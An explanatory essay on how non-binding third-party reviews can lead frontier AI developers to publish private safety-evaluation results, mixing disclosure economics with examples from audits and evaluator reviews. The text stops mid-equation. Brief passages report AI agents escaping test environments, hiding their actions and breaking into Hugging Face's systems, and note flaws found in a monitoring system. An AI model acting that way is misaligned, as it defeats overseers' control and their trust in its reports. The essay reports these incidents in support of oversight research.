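# How non-binding third-party reports can draw out AI developers' private evaluation results

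## What are these reports, and what do developers keep private?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. Frontier developers test whether their models could cause serious harm, and largely decide for themselves how much of what they find to publish. Outside organisations also test the models, or read the developers' evidence, and write their own reports. In most cases no law requires a developer to follow such a report's recommendations, or even to reply, but the report may still lead the developer to publish results it would otherwise have kept private.

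### What developers test for

Most of the testing concerns dangerous capabilities. A developer, or an evaluator working with it, gives the model tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, breaking into computer systems, copying itself, or deceiving the people who supervise it. For weapons, the usual measure is uplift, which is how much further a person gets with the model than without it. The developer then compares the result with a threshold in its own safety policy. Other tests concern safeguards, such as the model's training to refuse certain requests and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Testers attack these safeguards to find weaknesses, which is called red-teaming. Some developers also test whether a model could take over AI research.

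Results reach the public mainly through system cards, which developers publish with their models to describe tests and safeguards. Their contents vary a good deal. Brundage and colleagues looked at practice up to December 2025 and found that developers often left details of their methods out of system cards, and sometimes did not name the outside evaluators whose work they mentioned.

### What stays inside

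Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, list typical claims alongside the material a reader would need to check them. They use the claims as illustrations, and the last column gives their judgement of common practice, not a count.

| Published claim | What a reader would need | What is typically missing |
|---|---|---|
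| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging protocol, model version, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
| An outside red team found no CBRN uplift above the threshold | Protocol, threshold and its rationale, scope of the tests | Protocol and rationale |
| The model refuses 99% of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round its safeguards) | The jailbreaks, the model's written rules, scoring rules, the model version tested | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
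| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method, testers from outside the company |

A published conclusion usually rests on a fuller set of scores or answers. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the lowest probability an employee could choose on the central question was "below 50%", and that one employee had never answered that question directly. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but relied on evidence from outside the risk report to reach that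 conclusion.

A score also means little without details of the test protocol, such as the number of attempts, the tools and the choice of problems. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card includes a table of several models' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that none of these numbers were comparable except those for two of Anthropic's own earlier models. OpenAI scored one model on a mathematics contest by majority vote over 64 attempts, and its next model by majority vote over 8. Outsiders had enough information to notice these mismatches, but according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, developers almost never publish the protocol for red-team tests of weapons uplift.

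*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers the models that developers use inside the company. It defines these by the work they do, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the developer's infrastructure, whether or not customers can use the same model. The paper recommends that developers disclose how long such models run without a human steering them, what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how the models score on tests of misalignment. Developers publish some information of this kind. For example, Anthropic released benchmark results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in cyber capability, before it released the model.

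To show how well safeguards work, developers need to test a model both before and after adding them. The first test shows what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, and the second shows what an ordinary user would encounter. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* concludes from leading companies' disclosures that they rarely evaluate both versions and often report results too vaguely to inform policy. Some results that seem to be kept private therefore don't exist. If a company never tested the model without safeguards, an outside report can at most get it to run that test.

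Developers also hold the records of what their models did when something went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents across the major developers in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments, and some hid what they had done. METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones.

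Developers' written policies seldom specify in advance which evaluation results they will share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety framework a score of 50% for sharing evaluation results. The company aimed to inform governments if a model reached a critical capability that posed an unmitigated risk, but it left itself discretion over what to tell them and did not commit to publishing evaluation reports on the models it deployed.

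### How much of the public record can a reader check?

Outsiders cannot count results that a developer has never mentioned, but public claims are easier to examine. *From Claim to Check*, an audit by Chaudhury presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and checked whether a reader could validate each one using only the information that came with it. Chaudhury scored the claims on a purpose-built, six-field rubric for whether someone else could reproduce them. Only 21%, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable.

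Most failures resulted from ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the test protocol, or a lack of access to the evaluation setting. For example, "low risk" has no fixed meaning, outsiders cannot check a finding of no uplift "above the threshold" without knowing the threshold, and they cannot reproduce a refusal rate measured on a private set of jailbreaks.

Chaudhury, the sole author, calls the audit a proof of concept, and it covers only 61 claims. Even if those were a random sample, sampling error alone would leave the true share anywhere between roughly 13% and 33%. Whether a claim passes the test also doesn't establish whether it is true. The 21% doesn't measure how much developers withhold either, because a result that is never made public produces no claim to audit.

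In a second audit, *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (shorter documents similar to system cards) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports from the benchmark project HELM. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of all claims were well supported. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% had no substantiation. The documents and scale differ too much from Chaudhury's to compare the percentages directly, but in both audits most claims fell short of the top grade.

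Evaluation reports, including those from third parties, have also had gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 for thoroughness, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but 0.35 on the access and resources the evaluators had and 0.15 on how the developer chose and paid them. Readers would often have known what an evaluator concluded without knowing what the evaluator had been able to see.

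### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Some of this material should stay private. A detailed account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon could itself help someone build one, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of CBRN threats for this reason. The same goes for a list of working jailbreaks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that knowledge of a classifier's weak points would help attackers if it leaked, and that information about a company's security architecture carries its own risks.

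Trade secrets are a separate concern. How a company divides its computing power can reveal its research strategy, or reveal a new training run to competitors well before the model is released. If rivals learned that a developer had moved much of its computing power to internal use, they might also speed up their own automated research, which would be bad for people outside the company as well as for its shareholders.

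These reasons justify keeping some facts private much better than others. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing the number of attempts in a coding test or the size of a staff survey. Developers may also avoid admitting that their models work with little human oversight because they fear scrutiny. Keeping that private protects the company's reputation but does not make anyone safer.

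A developer that does not publish everything can still publish a summary, publish a detail once it is no longer sensitive, or show the material in confidence to someone who reports on it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the strength of a claim should depend on which of these options the developer accepts. Under their proposal, a claim should not support a decision to release a model if even confidential reviewers cannot see the evidence for it.

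### What "non-binding" and "voluntary" mean

A report is non-binding when nobody is legally required to act on or respond to its findings and recommendations. The investigator may still be under contract. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but let the review appear without redactions.

Disclosure is voluntary if the developer could have declined to publish without legal penalty, even if it faced strong pressure from customers, journalists or its own earlier promises. Publishing a result that a law already requires the developer to publish is not voluntary, even if a non-binding report also recommended it.

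California's law SB 53 now imposes some duties of this type, and developers that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also take on reporting commitments. But Charnock and colleagues point out in their work on internal deployments that neither text specifies what developers should make public about the models they use internally. Developers still decide whether to publish most of their test results.

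### Four kinds of report

Non-binding reports differ in who starts them and in how much the writer gets to see.

An outside body can rate several developers on a scorecard without their consent, drawing mainly on published information and the developers' own answers. One example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its page about Anthropic, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, gives the company a 0 on a question about the main sources of user data that went into its models.

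A review of one model or one risk report normally starts with an agreement between the developer and the reviewer, and the developer supplies unpublished material. For METR's review of the Anthropic risk report, for example, Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public supplement and let the team discuss it with Anthropic's staff.

A company-wide assessment covers the models a developer uses internally and how it monitors them, and does not have to coincide with a product release. METR organised one as a pilot, and four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

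A post-incident investigation starts from a known failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then allowed an investigation by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, although the whole episode lasted two months. METR's report was 91 pages long. OpenAI's own 38-page report, released at the same time, covered the full two months in less depth.

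### Told to the investigator, told to the public, acted upon

A report can have three effects. The developer may tell the investigator something it has not published, the public may learn it from either of them, and the developer may change what it does. Any of these can happen without the others, and a report may have a large effect of one kind and very little of another.

In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026, outside evaluators learned much more than the public did. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and that OpenAI received a 61-page report on their findings. The public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability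 affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

More became public in the case of the Anthropic risk report. Anthropic told METR in correspondence about the employee who had not answered the central question, and METR published this in its review. METR expected Anthropic to correct its own report on this point, so it dropped the objection from an updated version of the review. Such a correction is voluntary disclosure. METR also advised Anthropic to survey more employees and word the questions more neutrally, but that would be a change in conduct, and Anthropic could correct the report without making it.

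## Why would a developer keep its results to itself?

A developer gains very little by withholding a bad result if customers, journalists and regulators know that it has one, because they can guess from its silence that the result is poor. Under certain conditions, this reasoning leads every developer to publish, whatever its result. Developers do withhold results, so some of those conditions must fail in practice.

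### The unraveling argument

Suppose a developer has run a safety test with possible scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest, and outsiders think each score is equally likely. The developer can only publish its true score or nothing, and it wants outsiders to think its model is as safe as possible. If outsiders see no score, they assume the average of the scores that a developer would withhold.

| Scores a developer would withhold | Outsiders' estimate if they see no score | Scores at which the developer would do better to publish |
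|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

By the last row, outsiders know the score even if the developer publishes nothing, because only a developer that scored 1 would stay silent. Economists call this unraveling. The steps don't have to happen one after another, since everyone involved can work through them in advance.

The argument goes back to Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*. Milgrom modelled a salesman whose commission rises with the amount a buyer purchases. The salesman has several pieces of data about the product's quality, which he can report, conceal or describe vaguely, but not misreport. Milgrom proved that if the buyer takes every report into account and allows for the salesman's motives, the salesman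 discloses everything relevant to the purchase.

The proof relies on averages. The salesman could always report everything, so he will report less only if that leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high as the full data would. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low. But a buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, so his estimates can't be too high either, and they always match what the full data would have given him.

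For an AI developer, the argument requires that:

- outsiders can check a published result, or the developer cannot lie about it
- outsiders know which results the developer has
- publishing costs the developer nothing
- outsiders treat silence as bad news and act accordingly
- the developer always benefits when outsiders think its result is better.

The audits of public claims found that published safety claims often don't meet the first condition. If readers cannot tell a sound result from a flattering one, a developer with a good result gains less from publishing it, and readers can infer less about a result from the developer's silence.

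### Publishing has a cost

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) built models in which disclosure is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) explains that the cost can come from making the information verifiable, or from what competitors, regulators or customers do with it. The developer publishes only if the improvement in outsiders' opinion is worth more than the cost. This creates a disclosure threshold, a score below which the developer stays silent.

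Suppose a developer's safety score x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and outsiders value the developer at the score they expect it to have. Everyone knows that the developer has a score, and publishing it costs c. If developers stay silent below a threshold x*, the average silent developer scores x*/2. A developer at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so x* − c = x*/2, which gives x* = 2c. A cost of 1/6 therefore keeps the lowest third of scores private. Outsiders think less of a silent developer, but not by enough to make publishing worthwhile for that third.

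AI developers face several costs of this kind.

Liability is one reason to withhold results. If a developer publishes evidence that it knew about a weakness and someone later exploits that weakness, the evidence could help an injured person sue. But withholding the result may also create legal trouble if it comes out later, so Bertomeu and colleagues include litigation risk from both disclosure and non-disclosure. If the risk from staying silent is larger, the net cost of publishing can be negative.

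A detailed account of how a developer got a model to perform a difficult task may show competitors which methods work. Regulators may respond to a worrying score with new requirements, and outsiders may ask why a developer is releasing a model that scored close to a danger threshold in the company's own safety policy. These risks to the developer tend to be greatest for the results the public has most reason to want.

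Release schedules can keep even favorable results private. Staff need time to document a test, remove hazardous details and get legal approval, but in the weeks before a launch they may be busy finishing the product. A developer that will not delay the launch may then publish a headline score without the protocol, or leave out a test that finished late.

Interviews with smaller AI companies suggest that some of these concerns matter in practice. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for companies that sell AI systems to US state and local governments. The study draws on interviews with nine vendors and ten public officials, and on 39 completed forms. Legal risk, competition and uncertainty about how readers would interpret the answers affected what vendors were willing to share, and vendors had little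 incentive to give detail. None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees. A frontier developer has more lawyers and more valuable secrets, so it could weigh these concerns quite differently.

Outsiders rarely know how large these costs are for a particular developer, and this changes how they should interpret silence. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, each company privately knows its own cost and publishes only if its result exceeds the value outsiders assign to a silent company plus that cost. Suppose, in the illustration above, that half of developers face no cost and the other half face a cost of 1/3. The average cost is still 1/6, but outsiders now value a silent developer at about 0.24. Developers with no cost publish any score above 0.24, while the others publish only scores above 0.57. About 40% of scores stay private, compared with 33% when every developer faces a cost of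 1/6.

One developer might therefore publish a score of 0.25 while another withholds a score of 0.55. Silence becomes a less reliable sign of a bad result, and a published bad result may only mean that the developer had little to lose by publishing it. Bertomeu and colleagues also fitted their model to earnings forecasts by company managers. Many contained bad news, which standard models with a fixed cost cannot explain, and the estimated costs were high on average and varied widely.

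The same paper shows that, contrary to a common belief, a cost of disclosure doesn't always lead some companies to stay silent. If extremely bad outcomes are common enough, outsiders may think so poorly of a silent company that every company prefers to disclose. In the illustration, the worst possible score is 0, so silence can do only limited damage. If outsiders believed that an unpublished result might reveal a catastrophic danger, and customers or regulators acted on that belief, a moderate cost of disclosure might not keep developers quiet.

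### Nobody can tell whether a result exists

A developer with a poor result can also stay silent because its silence looks the same as that of a developer that never ran the test. Dye introduced this idea in 1985, and Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) developed it mathematically. It is much harder to prove that no result exists than to prove that one does, which a developer can easily do by publishing it.

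This example keeps the uniform safety score but removes the cost of publishing. The developer has a result with probability p and publishes it only if the score is above the threshold x*. If it has no result, it cannot prove this, and outsiders should expect a score of 1/2.

The silent group contains two kinds of developer. A proportion 1 − p of all developers have no result, and their average score is 1/2. A proportion p·x* have a result below the threshold, and their average score is x*/2. At the threshold, publishing x* must be worth exactly as much as staying silent, so x* has to equal the average of the whole silent group:

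x* = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p·x* × x*/2] / [(1 − p) + p·x*]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(1 − p)(1 − 2x*) = p(x*)²

Adding (1 − p)(x*)² to both sides turns this into

(1 − p)(1 − x*)² = (x*)²

Now let s be the square root of 1 − p. Taking square roots gives s(1 − x*) = x*, and therefore

x* = s/(1 + s)

At p = 0.75, s is 1/2 and the threshold is 1/3. A quarter of all developers have no result, and their average score is 1/2. Another quarter (0.75 × 1/3) are withholding a result, and their average score is 1/6. Because the groups are the same size, the average across all silent developers is halfway between 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/3, which matches the threshold.

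| Probability that a developer has a result | Disclosure threshold | Proportion of silent developers that are withholding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 80% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

Because the threshold depends on a square root, a small doubt about whether a developer has run the test has a large effect. Even if 99% of developers have run it, those with the lowest 9% of scores can still withhold them, because outsiders can't tell these developers from the 1% that have not run the test. This lowers the value outsiders place on developers that have no result to publish. When 75% of developers have run the test (p = 0.75), the expected score of those that have not is 1/2, but outsiders value them at 1/3. Outsiders give the same value to developers that withhold a result, whose average score is 1/6.

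This kind of doubt is common in AI testing. If a developer publishes only a model's score with safeguards in place, readers may not know whether it also tested the model without them. They also may not know whether it tested models it uses internally or an earlier version of the model. The illustration treats p as fixed, but a developer might avoid running a test so that it has nothing to disclose.

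The cost of disclosing a result and doubt about whether the developer has one reinforce each other. In the illustration, a cost of 1/6 alone gives a threshold of 1/3, and so does a 75% chance of having a result. With both, solving an equation from Bertomeu and colleagues gives a threshold of about 0.52, so more than half of the developers with results keep them private.

Developers usually have many results rather than one, which gives them more room to select. Milgrom considered a salesman whose buyer can take in only a limited number of observations. In the equilibrium he described, the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. If a system card reports ten of thirty comparable scores, the reader should therefore assume that the other twenty are no better than the lowest of the ten. But the reader can only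 do this if they know that the developer had thirty scores.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) examines disclosure to an audience that does not know how much evidence exists. Its example is a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to outside investors. The manager can leave out the early part of the trading record, and investors do not know when trading began, so however long a record they see, there might be a worse period before it. An AI developer that tests a series of model versions, or several ways of prompting the same model, can similarly choose where the published series starts.

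Jiang also found that the manager sometimes discloses early losses that he could have left out. If every manager with a poor record published nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that managers with only slightly poor records would do better to publish theirs. In equilibrium, the manager therefore discloses some unfavourable results but can still hide others. For the same reason, a few bad scores in a system card are not good evidence that the developer has published all of them.

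### Silence goes unpunished

Even if publishing is free and everyone knows that a result exists, unraveling depends on how people respond to silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple experimental game, where a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then chose an action. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and receivers about their own beliefs, to see whether senders withheld information by mistake or because it worked.

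Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they received repeated feedback, so withholding bad news was a sensible response to them.

The experiment is good evidence that people do not automatically draw the inference that unraveling requires, but it doesn't show how sceptical readers of system cards are. Some are specialists who look for missing results as part of their job, and they are probably harder to mislead than the experiment's participants. Most users of AI models are not specialists, and they seldom learn what an unpublished result would have shown, so they get little of the feedback that might make them more suspicious.

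In the uniform illustration, suppose publishing is free and everyone knows the developer has a score, but a proportion n of the audience is trusting and still expects a score of 1/2 when the developer stays silent. The rest draw the correct inference from silence. The value of staying silent is then n/2 + (1 − n)x*/2, and setting this equal to x* gives x* = n/(1 + n). If half the audience is trusting, the lowest third of scores stay private, the same share as when there is a 25% chance that no result exists. If a tenth is trusting, the lowest 9% stay private.

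Some customers may suspect a bad result and buy the product anyway. In Milgrom's model, the buyer cares about quality because he will use the product himself. A company that buys access to a coding model benefits from its coding skill, but most of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on other people. Even if the company correctly infers from a developer's silence that the model did badly on a weapons test, it may have little commercial reason to switch.

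Suppose that, in the version with a publication cost of 1/6, outsiders' opinion of the safety score affects the developer only half as much as before. The gain from publishing at the threshold then falls from x*/2 to x*/4, and the threshold doubles from 1/3 to 2/3. If the opinion matters only a third as much as it did originally, no developer gains by publishing, however good its score.

Capability scores, by contrast, help sell the model. A developer can put a high coding or mathematics score in its launch announcement to show customers what they would get for their money. Low risk scores seldom win customers, and high ones lead to awkward questions. Kuehnert and colleagues saw this commercial motive in the FactSheets. Governments wanted FactSheets so they could check products before buying them, but vendors often treated them as marketing tools or low-risk obligations.

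Some results are good news for one audience and bad news for another. A model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities may attract security companies and alarm regulators. If the developer says nothing, it is unclear whether it would rather people assume a high score or a low one. Developers do sometimes publish such results, as Anthropic did with Mythos's large jump in cyber capability, but a developer that expected a stricter regulatory response could reasonably withhold them.

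*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) explains that in the standard models of unraveling, any group that stays silent includes someone who would strictly prefer to reveal their information, which breaks the group up. The paper studies cases in which no one gains from revealing everything. For example, a customer who proves exactly how much she would pay for a product lets a monopolist charge her that amount. The paper finds that outcomes in such cases can range from full disclosure to none. A developer negotiating with a government could be in a similar position if showing exactly how strict a rule it could accept made that rule more likely.

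Audiences may also misunderstand what a developer publishes. Vendors in the FactSheet study worried about how people would interpret their answers. But Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, show that misunderstanding can encourage disclosure. In their model, a company knows its own value and can pay to release information about it, which investors then observe with random error. Investors know about the error and allow for it, and the company cares about their average reaction.

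The error makes it harder for investors to distinguish a company that only just found disclosure worthwhile from better companies that also disclosed. The weaker company gets some of the credit due to the stronger ones, whereas investors would place it among the worst if it stayed silent. If the cost of disclosure is small, every company discloses. If the cost is higher, there are two possible equilibria, one with more disclosure than the other. In the equilibrium with more disclosure, raising the cost further leads even more companies to disclose, because disclosure must bring a larger benefit to justify the larger cost, and it does so when only the very worst companies stay silent.

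So lowering the cost of publication does not always lead to more of it. The paper links the more familiar pattern, in which higher costs reduce disclosure, to settings with little disclosure to begin with. Detailed safety results seem closer to that case, since developers often leave out their test protocols. The model also assumes that investors know the company has information to disclose, but they often don't know whether a developer has AI test results.

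Company behaviour suggests that the pressure to disclose is weak. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored in the middle (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). If outsiders strongly punished silence, the leading companies should have been competing for the highest scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one.

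The ratings measure openness in general, covering subjects such as training data and computing power as well as test results. On testing, companies tended to publish results but said little about their methods, and outsiders often could not reproduce the tests. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers, who may ask suppliers for information that ordinary users never request. But with only 13 companies compared, the effect of the customers is difficult to separate from the priorities of each company's management.

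## How can a report without force change that choice?

An investigator with no power over a developer can still make silence more or less attractive to the developer. If a report makes outsiders think worse of silence, or makes silence riskier, the disclosure threshold falls and the developer publishes more. The threshold rises if the report makes silence look more innocent.

No economic model seems to cover exactly this situation, in which an investigator's report binds nobody and a developer chooses what to publish. The closest is in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2020). It starts from the model in which outsiders can't tell whether a company has a result, and adds a financial analyst who may discover the result and publishes it truthfully. Like an AI evaluator, the analyst can't make the company do anything,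 but the analyst can write without the company's permission, which an evaluator often needs. The model also doesn't include recommendations, so it can show how much the public learns but not whether the company changes its conduct.

The earlier example, with its uniform safety score between 0 and 1, can also illustrate each effect a report might have. Its numbers show the direction of each effect and are not estimates for real developers.

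### Showing that a result exists

Suppose an investigator writes that a developer tested its model without safeguards but would not allow the scores to appear in the report. Readers learn that the developer has scores, though not what they are, so they can distinguish its silence from that of a developer that never ran the test.

In the illustration, if the report raises from 75% to 96% the probability that the developer has a result, the threshold below which the developer withholds results falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and it withholds half as many. If publishing is free and the report proves that a result exists, the developer publishes it, however bad it is. A cost of publishing limits this effect. With a cost of 1/6, the same proof lowers the threshold only from about 0.52 to 1/3.

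Investigators can also reduce doubt about whether a developer has a result by reporting which tests nobody ran. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that a verifier's final report identify untested conditions and limits on the verifier's access. Readers who know which tests nobody ran have more reason to be suspicious when a developer says nothing about the others. A developer that has no result also benefits, because an outsider has confirmed this and the developer couldn't prove it alone.

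Whether a report changes the developer's choice depends heavily on how readers respond. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes several ways to publish an assessment, including a bare statement that names the developer and gives the purpose and dates of the review. With such a statement, only the developer receives the findings. In theory, readers should become suspicious if the developer then publishes nothing, since they know that it has the findings. The paper warns that readers may instead take the developer's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate. This worry is realistic, because many people in an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin were not sceptical enough about missing information. Readers would be less likely to mistake a report for an endorsement if it named the particular result that the developer had withheld.

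A developer that expects such a report may publish its results first. *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure*, by Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider, models a company manager who knows that information may leak. Some leaks reveal the company's value, while others reveal only that the manager is withholding information. Leaks in the model happen by chance, but a report that mentions a result without giving it has the same effect on what outsiders know as the second kind of leak.

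Let q be the probability that a report exposes a silent developer as having a result. Outsiders then know that the score is below the threshold, and they value the developer at x*/2. If no report exposes the developer, outsiders give it the average value V of all the silent developers that remain:

V = [(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − q)x* × x*/2] / [(1 − p) + p(1 − q)x*]

A developer at the threshold does equally well by publishing or by taking its chances, so

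x* = q × x*/2 + (1 − q)V

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, these two equations reduce to x*² + x* = 1/3, so the threshold is about 0.26, down from 0.33 without the risk of exposure. It would fall further if V did not rise to about 0.40. V rises because outsiders know that reports expose half of the developers that are hiding something, so they think better of silent developers that no report has exposed.

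If the report also revealed the score, the threshold would rise to about 0.39. A developer at the threshold loses nothing when outsiders learn its true score, because that score equals its payoff from staying silent. But it loses if they learn only that it is hiding a score, because they then group it with all the developers with worse scores. Ebert and colleagues prove more generally that companies disclose less as leaks become more informative.

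They also find that more frequent leaks don't always help. In one of their examples, the manager has information 80% of the time and 90% of leaks reveal the value. As leaks become more likely, the threshold rises from about 0.31 to 0.36 when the chance of a leak is 72%, then falls. An occasional report that usually includes the scores could therefore make developers slightly more secretive.

### Finding the result itself

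When an investigator finds and publishes a result, the public learns it whatever the developer decides. The prospect of this also affects what the developer chooses to publish. Frenkel and colleagues show that whether the developer publishes more or less depends on what the investigator tends to find.

An investigator that is good at finding results developers already hold can also make it safer for a developer to hide them, an effect called crowding out. If neither the investigator nor the developer has published anything, outsiders can treat the investigator's failure to find a result as some evidence that there was nothing to find. They are then less suspicious of the developer's silence, so the developer can safely hide more.

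An investigator may instead be good at producing results that developers lack, for example by running tests they skipped. The investigator will then often publish a result for a developer that never ran the test. Developers that still have no published result are more likely to be hiding one, so outsiders think worse of them. This leads developers to publish more of their own results, an effect called crowding in.

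Let h be the chance that the investigator finds a result that the developer holds, and m the chance that it produces one that the developer lacks. If the investigator publishes nothing, outsiders revise the probability that the developer has a result from p to

p′ = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − m)]

They do this before concluding anything from the developer's own silence. The threshold is then s/(1 + s), where s is now the square root of 1 − p′, the same as for an uninvestigated developer that has a result with probability p′. The table uses p = 0.75.

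| What the investigator finds | Probability of a result if the investigator publishes none | Disclosure threshold | Share of the developer's results that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 0.33 | 33% |
| Half of what the developer holds | 60% | 0.39 | 19% |
| Half of what the developer lacks | 86% | 0.27 | 27% |
| Half of both | 75% | 0.33 | 17% |

When an investigator finds half of a developer's results, the developer publishes 61% of its results instead of 67%. But the public now learns 81% of them, because the investigator publishes half of what the developer withholds. Judging the investigator only by what the developer publishes would therefore make it look like a failure.

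Frenkel and colleagues prove that more analyst coverage always brings outsiders' estimates closer to the truth, even when companies respond by publishing less. The companies that stop publishing have results close to the threshold, and outsiders already value a silent company at about that level, so their estimates of these companies are only slightly off. The analyst also reveals some of the worst results, which outsiders had greatly overestimated. In the illustration, the average squared error in outsiders' estimates falls from about 0.037 to 0.031 when the investigator finds half of what the developer holds.

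An evaluator that reads a developer's internal files is in the crowding-out case, because the files contain only what the developer has. The effect of an evaluator that tests a released model from outside is less clear. In one example from Frenkel and colleagues, an analyst has one source inside the company and one outside it. The outside source is equally useful whether or not the manager is informed, and however good it is, it doesn't affect the company's threshold for publishing. Only the inside source affects the threshold, and it makes the company publish less. By that reasoning, evaluators who test a public model without knowing what the developer has tested would add to what the public learns but not change how much the developer withholds.

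There is some evidence of crowding out in financial markets. In *Shaping Liquidity* (2013), Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues studied how companies respond when outside events change the supply of public information about them. For instance, when brokerage firms merged or closed, some companies were left with fewer analysts covering them. According to Frenkel and colleagues, these companies gave more earnings guidance a quarter later, which made up for only part of the lost information.

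The companies that lost analysts wanted their shares to be easy to trade, and uncertainty about their earnings made trading harder. An AI developer gets no similar benefit from replacing missing information about weapons tests. If evaluators stopped writing about its safety results, it might welcome the lack of attention. The financial evidence is therefore more informative about how companies react to losing analysts than about how a developer would react to gaining an evaluator.

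Outside claims that nobody can check also tend to make companies disclose less. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) examines news that may be accurate or noise, when investors can't tell which. In its basic model, the news can be accurate only if the manager has information. If good news about the company appears and the manager says nothing, investors infer that the news is false, because a manager with such a good result would have published it. If the news is false, the manager is more likely to have no result at all, so investors are less suspicious of the silence.

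Managers never publish results below a lower threshold and always publish results above a higher one. Between the two, they publish some of the time, and more often when the result is better. They disclose less than they would if the news were pure noise, because even the lower threshold is above the single threshold that would apply in that case. An evaluator that shows its evidence avoids this problem, since readers can judge whether the evaluator is right without relying on the developer's silence.

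### Being caught

A developer may also lose more if an investigator exposes a bad result than if the developer had published it. Customers and journalists may forgive a poor score more easily than an attempt to hide one.

Suppose everyone knows that the developer has a result, and publishing it costs c. If the developer stays silent, an investigator finds and publishes the result with probability q, and the developer then suffers an extra loss k from the embarrassment. A developer with score x gets x − c by publishing. By staying silent it gets x − k if the investigator finds the result, and x*/2 if not. At the threshold, the two choices are worth the same:

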